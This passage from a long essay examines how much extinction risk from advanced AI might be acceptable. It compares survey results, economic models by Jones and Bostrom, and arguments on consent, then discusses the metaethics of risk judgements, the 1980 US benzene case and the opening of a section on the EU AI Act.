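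The article does not show how Noetel got from the forecasts to these ratios. He seems to be comparing expected deaths per year, since 4,000 times the airlines' toll of 150 is 600,000. Superforecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament put the chance that AI would kill at least a tenth of humanity by 2100 at about 2.1 per cent, including a 0.4 per cent chance of extinction. Counting eight billion deaths for extinction and 800 million for the lesser catastrophe gives about 46 million expected deaths, or about 600,000 a year over 75 years. The tournament's AI experts gave 12 per cent and 3 per cent, which comes to about 28,000 times the airlines' toll. These results are close to Noetel's ratios, but he may have used another method.

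If that is the calculation, the 4,000 is an average over futures in which AI kills nobody and a few in which it kills hundreds of millions or more, not a count of current deaths. Noetel compares the risk to five Dreamliners crashing every day. The two have the same expected toll, as the dam and the bad bend in the road did, but people who particularly want to avoid disasters might think the comparison too mild. Those who distrust forecasts about 2100 might think it alarmist.

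The limit also depends on the unit of measurement, and the 94 per cent may not all have had the same standard in mind. A yearly toll of 150 corresponds to a chance of extinction of about 1 in 53 million a year. But "as safe as flying" could also mean one death per 30 million uses. If people used AI systems a billion times a day, that standard would permit about 12,000 deaths a year, eighty times as many as flying causes.

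Their answers also changed when the question included benefits. Half the respondents would not accept even a 1 per cent risk of catastrophe in exchange for solving climate change and adding 20 years to people's lives. If the other half would, and the same people answered both questions, at least 44 per cent of the sample demanded airline safety in one answer and accepted a risk far greater than any airline's in the other. These answers need not contradict each other, because the first question was about a standard and the second was about a trade, and as Fischhoff argued, people choose between options.

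In the survey, 80 per cent also said they would support delaying advanced AI by ten years to reduce the risk of catastrophe from 5 per cent to 0.5 per cent, and a majority would support even a 50-year delay. Noetel concludes that Australia should regulate AI specifically, as it does aviation. The public preferences reported in the survey support his conclusion, but a supporter of faster development could say that respondents would choose differently if they believed they would miss out on a cure because of the delay.

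### Growth against extinction

Economists try to put the benefits and the risk into one calculation. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, imagines that AI makes consumption grow at a rate g for as long as people use it, but that each year of use carries a risk d of killing everyone. If they use it for T years, humanity survives with probability exp(−dT). A planner who wants to make expected welfare as high as possible chooses T to maximise

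exp(−dT) × u(c), where c = exp(gT).

Here c is consumption per person, with today's level set at 1, and u(c) is the welfare it gives. Being dead counts as zero welfare. As a simplification, all the growth and danger arrive at once, and the survivors then consume c every year forever. Population size and the planner's discount rate only scale the whole expression, so they don't affect the choice.

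One more year of AI costs d × u(c), the chance of losing everything, and gains g × c × u′(c), where u′(c) is the welfare from a little extra consumption. The planner should stop when the two are equal, which means when

u(c) / (c × u′(c)) = g / d.

The left side, which Jones calls v, is the value of a year of life measured in years of consumption. He puts it at about 6 for the United States today. This comes from the "value of a statistical life", which economists usually infer from how much money people accept for taking small risks. If workers want $1,000 for an extra 1 in 10,000 chance of death, 10,000 such workers receive $10 million for one expected death. For a 40-year-old with 40 years left to live, that is $250,000 per year of life, about six times average annual consumption of $40,000.

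Jones supposes growth of 10 per cent and a risk of 1 per cent a year, so g/d is 10. The planner keeps using AI until v has risen from 6 to 10. How long that takes depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer, which economists measure with the curvature parameter of the welfare function. At a curvature of 1, which is logarithmic utility, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of welfare. At higher values, each doubling adds less than the one before.

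| Curvature | Formula for v | Consumption when v reaches 10 | Years of AI | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 + log c | 54.6 times today's | 40 | 33% |
| 2 | 7c − 1 | 1.57 times today's | 4.5 | 4% |
| 3 | 6.5c² − 0.5 | 1.27 times today's | 2.4 | 2% |

In the first row, for example, log c must rise by 4, which means c must grow by a factor of exp(4), or about 54.6. This takes 40 years at 10 per cent growth a year, and the chance of surviving 40 years at a risk of 1 per cent a year is exp(−0.4), or 67 per cent.

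The limit here applies to the yearly risk, d, which has to be below g/6, or about 1.7 per cent, so the 33 per cent should not be quoted as a limit on total risk. If d is 2 per cent instead of 1, g/d falls to 5, which is below the current value of life, and the planner never starts, whatever the curvature. Jones says that his two values of d are "completely made up", yet the planner accepts a one-in-three chance of extinction at the lower value and none at the higher.

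People with the same welfare function can still disagree about how much risk to accept if their consumption differs. With a curvature of 2, v is 2.5 for somebody with half the average American consumption and 13 for somebody with twice the average. In return for 10 per cent growth, the poorer person should accept a risk of up to 4 per cent a year, and the richer less than 0.8 per cent. At a risk of 1 per cent a year, only the poorer person would want to use AI.

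Jones's second model does give a limit on total risk. In this model, society faces a one-time risk of extinction if it adopts AI, and ordinary growth of 2 per cent a year if it doesn't. Jones also considers AI that immediately makes consumption infinite, and AI that halves the death rate, raising the average lifespan from 100 years to 200. The limits are as follows.

| Curvature | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the death rate | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and half the death rate |
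|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

Infinite wealth adds little welfare in the lower rows. With a curvature of 2, welfare is 6 today and can never exceed 7, however much people consume, and ordinary growth would eventually provide much of that gain anyway. Longer lives add far more, because they are worth having even when people are too rich to gain much from extra goods.

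Caring more about the future can raise or lower the limit. When Jones discounts future welfare less, the limit for infinite consumption at a curvature of 2 falls from 7.1 to 3.1 per cent, because extinction destroys more of what the planner values. If AI also halves the death rate, the same change raises the limit from 30.4 to 91.2 per cent. The model keeps the birth rate the same, so with fewer deaths the population grows faster for ever, and the planner counts everybody in it.

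Economists can estimate curvature from how people save and insure themselves, but whether a planner should apply that estimate to the survival of humanity is a value judgement. Jones finds it "unappealing" that, with a curvature of 1 or less, the planner would accept any risk short of certain extinction in return for infinite consumption. He takes this as consistent with the many economists who use higher values. That is a reasonable way to choose a parameter, but it uses a judgement about acceptable risk to help choose the formula that is supposed to determine how much risk is acceptable.

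The figure of 6 also comes from small risks that people faced one at a time, and Fischhoff's objection applies to it. Jones points out that his planner regards a 10 per cent chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10 per cent of the population. Many people would disagree, and he notes that their view could lead to lower limits.

Other economists have instead asked how much consumption a planner would give up to remove the risk. In one of the cases in *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), the planner would give up at least 10 per cent of consumption every year to avoid even small chances of extinction. The faster growth that makes AI worth a gamble also makes the planner willing to give up more for safety, because extinction would destroy a richer future.

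### Deaths from waiting

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who did much to draw attention to extinction risks, leaves consumption out of his simplest model and counts only years of life. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, rejects the comparison of advanced AI to Russian roulette. He compares it to risky surgery for a patient who will otherwise die, since some 170,000 people die every day without it. He assumes that people have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans, kept everybody as healthy as a 20-year-old, they could expect about 1,400. Launching it immediately with a probability x of killing everyone therefore increases life expectancy if

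(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true whenever x is below 97.1 per cent. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 33.3 per cent.

These limits depend on counting a year in the distant future as much as next year. At a discount rate of 3 per cent, which Bostrom also considers, the 40 years count as about 18 and the 1,400 as about 33, so the limit falls from 97 to 44 per cent.

They also depend on launching now and never launching being the only options. Bostrom then lets people wait while researchers make AI safer, which changes the limit completely. The delays below come from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* and are for a risk that starts at 80 per cent, without discounting. The last column follows from the delay and the rate of progress.

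| Yearly fall in the risk, as a share of what remains | Best delay | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 14.3 years | 69% |
| 10% | 13.8 years | 19% |
| 50% | 4.6 years | 3% |
| 90% | 1.9 years | 1% |

Once the risk has fallen to 19 per cent, another year of safety work would lower it by a tenth, or 1.9 percentage points. But one person in forty would die during that year and lose an 81 per cent chance of a very long life, an average loss of 2.0 points across everyone. The loss now slightly exceeds the gain, so waiting is no longer worthwhile. Someone who starts from a risk of 20 or 50 per cent should also launch at 19 per cent, but would get there sooner.

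All four rows use the same value judgements, but the acceptable risk ranges from 69 per cent to 1 per cent because the facts about safety research differ. This is a problem for the proposal that scientists should estimate the risk and the public should set the limit, because it may be impossible to set a sensible limit until somebody has estimated what waiting would achieve.

For many of the settings he considers, Bostrom prefers to develop advanced AI quickly and then pause briefly before deploying it, when researchers can study the actual system. He also warns that a badly designed pause could move the work to less careful developers or into the military. He says a delay of 50 years might make sense if medicine were about to slow ageing without advanced AI, because most people alive now could still expect to see the launch.

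The calculation deliberately covers only people who already exist and counts only their own years of life, and Bostrom says it does not by itself imply any policy. Old and sick people should generally want an earlier launch than young and healthy people, so averaging over everybody hides a conflict. In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström replies that most people also care about later generations, and that hardly anyone would accept a large chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in return for living to 1,000. He thinks it would be paternalistic to call those people confused about their own interests.

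The Australian survey gives him some support. On Bostrom's assumptions, about 22 per cent of the people alive today would die during a ten-year delay, and the delay would reduce the risk by only 4.5 percentage points. Yet 80 per cent of respondents favoured the delay. Perhaps they care about things Bostrom leaves out, or perhaps they don't believe AI would make them live for centuries. The survey doesn't show which explanation is right.

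Matthew Barnett thinks that people alive today should come first. In *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, Barnett (2026) argues for faster AI development because it would bring quicker medical progress and greater prosperity to billions of living people. He rejects an argument from Bostrom's earlier essay, *Astronomical Waste*. As Barnett explains it, faster progress might save billions of lives, but extinction would also prevent all future lives, so avoiding it matters far more than speed. In a comment posted as MatthewJBar, he objects that people alive today would count for little on this view. He also concedes that his own case depends largely on the risk being low.

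The expected number of deaths depends heavily on whether future people are counted. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, gives the example of releasing an AI model with a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone. That is 8,000 expected deaths if we count only the eight billion people now alive, but 10 billion if we count the 10¹⁶ people who might ever live on Earth, by one of Bostrom's estimates. Häggström has some sympathy for including future people but thinks doing so is an impractical detour, and he is wary of any argument that multiplies a tiny probability by a vast loss.

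Barnett has separately argued that if AI systems replaced humanity, their civilisation might have as much moral value as ours, so the usual case for delay depends on a preference for the human species. Supporters of delay can reply that it is legitimate to value humanity's survival for its own sake, or that nobody knows whether such systems would be conscious. Barnett also holds policymakers responsible for deaths that follow when rules delay medicine. One could object that disease causes those deaths, and that failing to bring about a cure is less wrong than killing. On that view, a life lost by waiting should count for less than a life lost to AI, whereas Bostrom's model counts them equally.

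### One person's limit

Some people name the risk they would accept without using a model. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson calls this number a person's "Faust parameter" and, according to Häggström, gives his own as 2 per cent. Aaronson would not consider a lower chance of extinction a good enough reason to stop AI development, because other dangers threaten humanity anyway and AI might save us from them. The forum post *Chad Jones paper modeling AI and x-risk vs. growth* treats Jones's limits as calculated values of the same parameter, and Aaronson's figure is close to Jones's 1.9 per cent for rapid growth at a curvature of 3. The agreement is mostly a coincidence, because Jones's planner accepts the risk for the sake of higher consumption, while Aaronson accepts it for protection from other dangers.

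Naming a number makes a person's attitude clear, but it doesn't show that anybody else should adopt that number. Häggström declines to name his own limit, saying only that it is far above 10⁻³⁰ and far below the present risk, which he judges to be in double-digit percentages. He also says that developers should have to show that the risk is small before they release a model.

He also warns against applying such a limit to one release at a time. If 2 per cent is acceptable for one model, it would presumably be acceptable for the next, and for every competitor's model. The chance of surviving 35 such releases is 0.98³⁵, or 49 per cent, which leaves a 51 per cent chance of extinction. To keep the total at 2 per cent over 35 releases, each could carry a risk of only about 0.06 per cent, or 1 in 1,700.

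This creates a problem for any company that judges each release separately, though it doesn't refute Aaronson, whose 2 per cent applies to AI development as a whole. However, the calculation assumes that each release adds a new, independent risk. The whole risk might instead come from one unknown fact, such as whether a certain training method fails in systems above a certain level of ability. In that case, if the first model above that level is safe, later ones may add little risk, and the total for 35 releases could be nearer to 2 per cent than to 51. Whether the risks are independent is a question about the technology.

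### Consent

None of these methods settles whether anyone may impose the resulting risk on people who have not agreed to it. Häggström imagines a taxi driver who offers to jump a rising bridge, which would save five minutes but carries a 1 per cent chance of killing the passengers. He observes that the driver at least asks them first. An AI company that releases a dangerous model would expose eight billion people, very few of whom it has asked. He acknowledges that the benefits of AI would be far greater than saving five minutes.

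Häggström draws on Hansson to explain why the rule that doctors normally need a patient's informed consent does not work for AI companies. Giving everyone a veto would be as unworkable here as it was for the dam, since a project that only one person in a million objects to still has 8,000 opponents in the world. Hansson thinks an arrangement without a veto should not be called informed consent, because people cannot opt out. Unlike a patient who refuses an operation, someone who objects to a risk of human extinction has no way to avoid it.

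Häggström proposes collective consent instead. In his 2025 paper he calls for elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it, and in his reply to Bostrom he calls for the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population. He criticises Bostrom for not discussing consent.

A majority is easier to obtain than unanimity, but it leaves some people exposed to a risk they did not accept. If 60 per cent of the world voted to go ahead, the other 40 per cent would still face the danger, and so would children and future generations, who had no vote. A majority of healthy people might also vote for a long delay, and a woman with a fatal illness could say that she never consented to losing her chance of a cure. Supporters of caution can answer that people have a stronger claim not to be put in danger than to receive a new treatment. This is plausible when the treatment does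 not yet exist, but it is unlikely to satisfy someone who thinks, as Barnett does, that a ban would lead to deaths.

Suppose instead that people have a right not to be exposed to risk, but that fair arrangements can override this right. Imposing the risk from AI would then be easier to justify if the medical and economic gains were shared widely than if a few companies kept them. But we can't calculate the largest acceptable risk from this principle alone.

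### Which disagreements evidence could resolve

Some disputes about the limit are factual, and research could narrow or end them. Others would remain no matter how much research was done, and several contain both a factual question and a moral one, which people tend to argue about together.

| Subject of dispute | Evidence that would help | What people could still dispute |
|---|---|---|
| How much safer AI becomes if developers wait | The record of safety methods on successive systems | How to weigh deaths from delay against deaths from AI |
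| Whether AI would greatly extend life | Trials of treatments that AI helped to develop | How many extra years justify a risk to everyone |
| Whether separate releases carry separate risks | Whether failures in different models have a common cause | How large the total risk may be |
| How much welfare extra wealth brings | Surveys, and studies of saving and insurance | Whether policy should follow those preferences |
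| Whether people consent | Votes and representative surveys in many countries | Whether a majority may bind everyone else |
| How much future people count | None that bears on it directly | The whole question |

Evidence about the first row could narrow the disagreement over the limit. If waiting achieved nothing, a risk of up to 97 per cent would be acceptable under Bostrom's simplest model, while Aaronson would accept up to 2 per cent and Jones's planner, with a curvature of 2 and no gain in lifespan, about 5 per cent. But if safety research halved the remaining risk every year, the person who cared only about living people's years of life should wait until it had fallen to about 3 per cent. Aaronson might still want it a little lower, but the two would then disagree only about a delay of months.

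## Whether the verdict "unacceptable" can be true or false

Suppose the dam's owner and the residents have no more evidence to gather. They agree on how likely the dam is to fail, what it would cost to strengthen and who gains from the electricity, but they use different limits for acceptable risk. When the residents say that the owner is wrong to call the risk acceptable, they might mean that she has made a mistake, as she would if she miscounted the houses in the valley, or they might only be expressing opposition.

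Two debates bear on whether the verdict "unacceptable" can be true or false. Risk researchers have argued for decades about whether risk is a physical quantity or something that societies construct, and moral philosophers have argued for much longer about whether any value judgement can be true. These are separate questions, though people easily mistake an answer to one for an answer to the other. For example, someone can think that the chance of a flood is entirely physical and also that there is no correct limit on how high that chance may be.

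### Risk as a quantity that experts measure

Technical risk analysts calculate risk, usually as an expected number of deaths. *The Epistemology of Technological Risk* quotes a typical result from the physicist Bernard Cohen, who wrote in 1985 that the worst meltdown that analysts normally consider would kill 50,000 people and has a probability of 1 in 100 million per reactor per year. That comes to 0.0005 expected deaths per reactor per year, which he described as "only about two per cent" of the average health effects of reactor accidents.

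These analysts are right that risk does not depend entirely on what people believe. The *Stanford Encyclopedia* entry gives the example of a person who doesn't know whether grass snakes are poisonous. She runs no risk of being poisoned by one, because they have no poison. Harm can also be real when nobody can detect it. Hansson imagines a chemical that raises the rate of lung cancer among 1,000 people from 10 to 10.5 per cent. Five more people would have cancer, but statisticians could not tell the increase from chance.

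Some people go further and say that experts can also measure whether a risk is acceptable. In *Risk and Rationality*, the American philosopher Shrader-Frechette (1991) calls them "naive positivists". She includes Chauncey Starr among them, and gives as an example of their view the rule that any risk below a certain probability is insignificant. But somebody has to choose that probability. Likewise, a reader who particularly fears accidents that kill 50,000 people at once could accept all of Cohen's figures and still reject his use of the word "only".

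Shrader-Frechette also doubts that experts measure the physical part of risk as well as they claim. In 1962 scientists predicted that plutonium buried at Maxey Flats in Kentucky would take 24,000 years to move half an inch. Ten years after the site opened, investigators found plutonium two miles away. The case should lower confidence in expert estimates, but it is just as much a problem for the view that risk is a matter of opinion, since people's beliefs had no effect on how far the plutonium moved.

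### Risk as something cultures construct

The anthropologist Mary Douglas and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued in *Risk and Culture* (1982) that how a group is organised determines which dangers it fears. They contrasted a "centre", whose members get their outlook from markets and hierarchies, with a "border" of sect-like groups, in which they placed environmentalists. They compared modern fears of pollution with beliefs in other cultures, such as a Transvaal people's belief that their queen's anger caused drought. Shrader-Frechette quotes them as saying that "any form of life can be justified".

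In a University of Stavanger podcast (2025), a guest calls it uncontroversial that risk is a social construction, so long as "risk" means the results of a risk assessment. Those results are judgements that analysts make in a particular society. Calling the danger itself a construction would be much more controversial.

Explaining why people hold a belief also doesn't show that it is false. A sociologist might find that the residents fear the dam because they belong to a close-knit village that distrusts outsiders, but the spillway gates could still jam. If the residents would have feared any dam, however strong, their fear is not evidence that this one is weak, or that it is strong. Similarly, an engineer at an AI company may dismiss catastrophe, and a campaigner may expect it, because their colleagues do, but we can't infer from their reasons how likely a catastrophe is.

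Shrader-Frechette accuses Douglas and Wildavsky of inconsistency. They write that no view of risk is better than another, yet treat environmentalists' fears as especially suspect and admit to a "bias toward the center". They also deny that their theory is relativistic, saying that they only describe what follows from preferring one form of social organisation to another. If that is all they do, the theory may explain why the residents and the owner disagree, but it can't show that both are equally right.

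Her other counterexamples are less effective. Shoe shops in the 1950s used X-rays to check whether shoes fitted, and stopped after researchers learned that the radiation was harmful. This shows that people can improve their estimates of risk, but a more careful relativist could accept all the research on radiation and say that only the limits are relative.

### Words that describe and evaluate

In *Risk: objective or subjective, facts or values* (2010), Hansson concludes that neither the physical nor the constructionist view is tenable. He regards both as failed attempts to remove the complexity from a complex concept. Statements about risk contain both facts and values, and he thinks researchers should identify each and work out how they combine. This is persuasive, but it doesn't settle the question for the owner and the residents. If a verdict combines an estimate with a value judgement,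 we still need to know whether the value judgement can be true.

Some philosophers doubt that the two parts can always be separated. They call a concept "thick" if it describes and evaluates at once. One of Hilary Putnam's examples was "cruel". To call a teacher cruel is to criticise him, but a historian can also report, as a plain fact, that a king's cruelty provoked a rebellion. The Swedish philosopher Niklas Möller has argued that "safe" and "risky" are thick too. A project report on CORDIS, the European Union's database of research results, takes the same position and argues that purely descriptive concepts cannot replace these concepts.

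Suppose a smaller dam could flood only a graveyard. To say whether the dam is safe, an engineer needs to know whether ruining a graveyard counts as harm, and she can't learn that from measurements of depth and flow. She could ask the villagers for a list of what they count as harm, but the list won't cover every case, and to extend it she would have to understand what they care about.

However, someone can master a thick concept and reject the evaluation that comes with it. An atheist may be able to predict which plays believers will call blasphemous without thinking there is anything wrong with those plays. The existence of thick concepts therefore doesn't show that the evaluations are correct.

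The argument is also weaker for "unacceptable" than for "risky", because "unacceptable" contains almost no description that a listener could use to check the verdict. Someone told only that a dam is unacceptable doesn't learn whether the problem is the danger, the noise or the view, whereas they would learn from "risky" that the dam could hurt people.

### Objectivity through criticism

Shrader-Frechette proposes a middle position, "scientific proceduralism", in which a judgement about risk can be objective even if it depends on values and might be wrong. The judgement becomes more objective if it explains and predicts events well, if people revise it when they learn new facts about probabilities, and if it survives criticism from scientists and the lay people the risk affects. She observes that courts already reason about value-laden questions of liability, and that some of their verdicts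 are better than others.

Prediction is a good test of an estimate, and the Maxey Flats estimate failed it. But no observation could refute the residents' limit of 1 in 100,000, so an argument that limits are objective has to rely on criticism rather than observation.

Shrader-Frechette reports that American safety rules once implied spending $30,000 to save the life of a car passenger and $5 million to save a steelworker, about 167 times as much. A critic can demand a reason for the difference without knowing the right figure. There may be a reason, for example that steelworkers have less control over the danger. If nobody can give one, at least one of the figures should change.

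It is less clear that criticism would lead everyone to the same limit. Shrader-Frechette thinks people can agree on general principles while disputing how to apply them. One of her examples is the principle that a risk is more acceptable the more the public consents to it. But people who think large benefits can justify a risk without consent, including some who work on AI, would reject that principle. The owner and the residents might each answer every objection and still disagree.

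### What "true" would mean

Suppose a resident says, "It is true that the risk from the dam is unacceptable," and the owner denies it. Philosophers working in metaethics, the study of the nature of moral judgements, have several accounts of what the two disagree about.

| Position | What the resident's sentence amounts to | Whether the owner is mistaken |
|---|---|---|
| Moral realism | The risk is unacceptable, whatever anyone thinks of it | Yes, if the resident is right |
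| Expressivism | The resident opposes the risk, and "it is true that" affirms her opposition | The resident can say so, and in saying so rejects the owner's standard |
| Relativism | The risk is unacceptable by the standard of the resident or her community | Not by her own standard, if it permits the risk |
| Error theory | The resident claims an objective moral fact, and no such facts exist | Yes, if she claims that the risk is objectively justified; the resident is mistaken too |
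| Constructivism | People choosing principles under suitable conditions would forbid the risk | Yes, if they would forbid it |

Realism fits the way people argue, since the residents talk as if there were a fact the owner could get wrong. Realists have more trouble explaining how anyone could find out what the right limit is. They may reply that some truths can't be detected, such as the five extra cases of lung cancer. But biologists could explain how a chemical causes cancer, whereas there is no agreed explanation of how facts about permissible risk would influence what people believe.

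Expressivists avoid this problem because they treat a moral judgement as an attitude. Many of them still call such judgements true, because they think "it is true that the risk is unacceptable" commits a speaker to no more than "the risk is unacceptable". But the residents' argument from an estimate and a limit to a verdict seems valid in the ordinary sense that its conclusion must be true if its premises are. Expressivists have to explain how that is possible if the limit and the verdict express attitudes. They can say that someone who opposes every risk above 1 in 100,000, and believes this one is 1 in 10,000, would be inconsistent not to oppose it. Philosophers still dispute whether that inconsistency is enough to explain the argument's validity.

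If relativism is correct, each side's verdict may be true by its own standard. The two sides would still disagree about what to do, because the reservoir cannot be both full and empty.

Error theory does not favour the owner, because it implies that no risk is objectively unacceptable or objectively justified. An error theorist who rejects the claim that AI companies are wrong to endanger humanity must also reject the claim that the benefits entitle them to do so.

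Constructivists have to specify the conditions under which people choose, and the verdict may depend on those conditions. The *Stanford Encyclopedia* entry compares two versions, in both of which people choose a society's rules before they know their position in it. Suppose 100,000 people use the dam's electricity and 500 of them live below it. In the economist John Harsanyi's version, each person assumes a 1 in 200 chance of living below the dam, and so a 1 in 2 million chance each year of dying in a flood. They choose whatever has the highest expected benefit, and might well accept that risk for cheap power. In the philosopher John Rawls's version, they don't know the odds and make the worst position as good as possible. They would reject the dam unless the people below it were better off than the worst-off people would be without it. Rawls meant his method for the basic rules of a society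 rather than for single dams, and the entry questions whether either version helps with real risks, since real people know who they are.

None of this implies that the outcome will show who was right. The entry gives an example that makes it hard to accept, as a utilitarian could, that the right decision is whichever turns out best. A bridge has a 50 per cent chance of collapsing under one very heavy load, nobody reinforces it, and it holds. Most people would still say that the decision not to reinforce it was wrong. If so, the fact that a dam stands for a century does not show that its owner was right. It is weak evidence even about the estimated chance of failure, because a dam with a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing each year would last a century about 90 per cent of the time. Likewise, if advanced AI arrives without a catastrophe, that alone won't show that the risk was acceptable. A catastrophe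 alone wouldn't settle the question either, because very small risks sometimes come about.

### From "is" to "ought"

In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), David Hume complained that writers on morality move from claims about what is the case to claims about what ought to be, without explaining how the second follow from the first. To call a risk unacceptable is to make a claim about what ought to be, because it means that somebody ought not to impose or bear the risk. An estimate is a claim about what is the case, so the residents needed their second line, the limit, to get from the estimate to the verdict.

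People often argue that a risk is acceptable without stating the value judgement their argument depends on. Travis (1988) describes an American court that suggested finding an acceptable level of risk from chemicals by looking at everyday activities such as driving. By the figures given, a person has about a 2 in 100 lifetime chance of dying in a car accident, and few people consider that unacceptable. It follows that a factory may impose a 2 in 100 chance of fatal cancer on its neighbours only if we add the implausible value judgement that people may impose on others any risk those others put up with for their own convenience.

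Hume's point is about which conclusions follow from which premises, and it doesn't show that value judgements are false or arbitrary. Similarly, the dam has a height even though nobody can deduce it from premises that contain no information about height.

*Seven Myths of Risk* (Hansson, 2000) distinguishes two senses of "unscientific". A statement is unscientific in the strong sense if it contradicts science, as creationism does, and in the weak sense if it does not rest on science. Every decision rule is unscientific in the weak sense, including the rule that nobody should act against a hazard until scientists have proved that it exists. A sceptic who wants proof of danger before governments restrict AI therefore relies on a value judgement, just like someone who wants proof of safety before companies release it.

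### Defining the gap away

The residents could try to avoid the value judgement by defining "unacceptable" as "above 1 in 100,000 a year". "The dam's risk is unacceptable" would then be a factual claim, as it is when "unacceptable" means "over the legal limit", and the owner would have to agree.

She would have conceded very little, because she could still say, "I grant that it is unacceptable in your sense, but why shouldn't I run the dam?" If she then defined "unacceptable" as "above 1 in 1,000 a year", each side's verdict would be true under its own definition. They would still disagree as much as before about whether to lower the water, but their definitions would hide that disagreement.

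G. E. Moore used a similar argument in *Principia Ethica* (1903) against every attempt to define "good" in natural terms. He thought that for any proposed definition, someone could sensibly ask whether a thing that met it was really good. The argument proves less than he hoped, because people could once sensibly ask whether water was H₂O, even though it is. A realist can therefore say that being unacceptable just is a certain combination of probability, severity, benefit and consent, even if the word "unacceptable" doesn't mean that combination. But chemists discovered what water is by investigating it, and the realist would also need to argue for her combination rather than stipulate it.

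"The estimate exceeds limit L" is a factual claim, while "L is the right limit" is an evaluative one. Shrader-Frechette points out that a law can give people a reason to obey a limit that lawmakers simply chose, just as promises and contracts are binding even though people made them up. We can still ask whether the lawmakers chose well.

### Disagreement that outlasts the evidence

The error theorist J. L. Mackie argued in *Ethics* (1977) that people's different ways of life explain the variety of moral codes better than the idea that some people perceive objective values badly. Limits on risk seem to support his argument, since regulators, engineers and residents have disagreed about them for generations, often with the same figures in front of them.

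Some of that disagreement isn't about values, though. The owner profits from a full reservoir, which may affect her judgement. People who accept the same official figure may privately trust it to different degrees. Nobody knows how much disagreement would remain if everyone had the same beliefs and nothing to gain.

The argument also undermines itself if it assumes that lasting disagreement among informed people means there is no fact of the matter. Philosophers have long disagreed about whether moral judgements can be objectively true. By that principle, there would be no fact about this question either, so error theory could not be true.

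Disagreement does give people a reason to be less confident. If the owner, who is careful and well informed, reaches the opposite verdict, a resident who believes there is a right answer should consider that she may be wrong. But it doesn't follow that every limit is as good as every other. Shrader-Frechette objects that relativists start from the claim that all judgements about risk are imperfect and wrongly conclude that they are all equally imperfect.

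The two sides can also improve their limits by arguing. The residents might ask the owner whether she would let her own children live below the dam. If she wouldn't, she has to find a relevant difference between her children and the residents or change her limit. She might ask the residents about their village's gas store, which exposes the next village to a 1 in 20,000 chance of disaster each year. If they want to keep it, they have to find a relevant difference between the gas store and the dam or change their limit. The resulting limits would be less arbitrary than the original ones, even though nobody has measured anything new.

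### One in a billion and one in a thousand

Extreme cases are perhaps the best evidence that some verdicts are simply correct. The U.S. Supreme Court considered two of them in its 1980 decision on benzene, a chemical that causes leukaemia. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates American workplaces, had lowered the limit for benzene in the air from ten parts per million to one. The Court upheld a ruling against the new limit by five votes to four. Justice John Paul Stevens wrote that the law allowed OSHA to act only against a "significant" risk and required it to show that one existed.

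"Some risks are plainly acceptable and others are plainly unacceptable," Justice John Paul Stevens wrote in the US Supreme Court's 1980 benzene case, in a part of the opinion that only two other justices joined. He gave two examples. If a drink of chlorinated water had a one in a billion chance of causing a fatal cancer, he wrote, the risk clearly could not be considered significant. If regularly breathing petrol vapour that contained 2 per cent benzene had a one in a thousand chance of being fatal, he thought a reasonable person "might well" consider the risk significant.

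The odds differ by a factor of a million largely because one figure is for a single drink of water and the other is for regular exposure to the vapour. Someone who has five drinks of water a day for 70 years has about 128,000 drinks. At one in a billion each, her lifetime risk is about 1 in 8,000, or about an eighth of the risk from the vapour.

Almost everyone would accept a 1 in a billion lifetime risk to one person to give a city clean water, but would not let an employer impose a 1 in 10 chance of death on a worker to save a few minutes. These verdicts are clear because the odds, the benefits and considerations of consent all support the same verdict in each case. The probability alone doesn't make them clear, since a patient may reasonably accept a 1 in 10 chance of dying in an operation that could save her life.

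Such cases count heavily against the idea that any limit is as good as any other, but they don't show that realism is true. A realist will say that everybody recognises the same fact, but an expressivist can say that everybody has the same attitude, and a relativist can say that every community's standard happens to agree. The cases also don't show where to draw the line between acceptable and unacceptable risks. But the lack of a sharp line doesn't prove that there is no difference, since day differs from night even though there is no exact moment when one becomes the other.

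The dispute over benzene was about a risk in between. An industry witness had estimated that the existing exposure would cause at most two deaths every six years among about 30,000 workers, which is at most 1 in 90,000 per worker per year, or 1 in 2,000 over a 45-year career. OSHA refused to rely on this estimate, and Stevens listed three possible reasons: OSHA might have thought that the new standard would save more lives than that, that saving two lives every six years was worth the cost, or that the law required the lowest feasible exposure regardless. Only the second reason depends on a value judgement about how much risk is too much, and Stevens could not tell from OSHA's explanation whether it had made that judgement.

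The justices who ruled against OSHA also disagreed about who should make that judgement and how. Warren Burger, the chief justice, called it a policy judgement for the Secretary of Labor, who is responsible for OSHA. Lewis Powell thought the law required the costs of a standard to bear a reasonable relationship to its benefits. William Rehnquist thought Congress should have decided for itself whether anyone should ever disregard the statistical possibility of future deaths because of the cost of preventing them. He called this one of the most difficult issues a decision-maker could face.

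If moral realism is correct, there may be a true answer to whether a 1 in 2,000 chance of death over a career is too much to impose to make benzene cheaper. A union official who says it is too much may be right. If so, she could truthfully say that her opponents are mistaken, but not that the question is settled, because people who know the evidence as well as she does still dispute it.

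## How AI laws, codes and company policies decide what is unacceptable

The justices in the benzene case disagreed about who should decide how much risk is too much, and anyone who writes rules for AI has to answer the same question. Legislators can decide which risks are unacceptable and write the answer into the rule, or they can leave the decision to someone else. The European Union's legislators did both in the AI Act of 2024. They banned some uses of AI, and for many others they required the companies that make the systems to judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

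### What the EU bans

*Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (Gasiola, Cen and Zufall, 2026) identifies three levels of risk in the Act. Unacceptable-risk systems are illegal, high-risk systems must meet a list of requirements, and minimal-risk systems have no requirements. Article 5 lists the illegal practices, which include some kinds of manipulation and social scoring and, with exceptions, police use of live facial recognition in public places.

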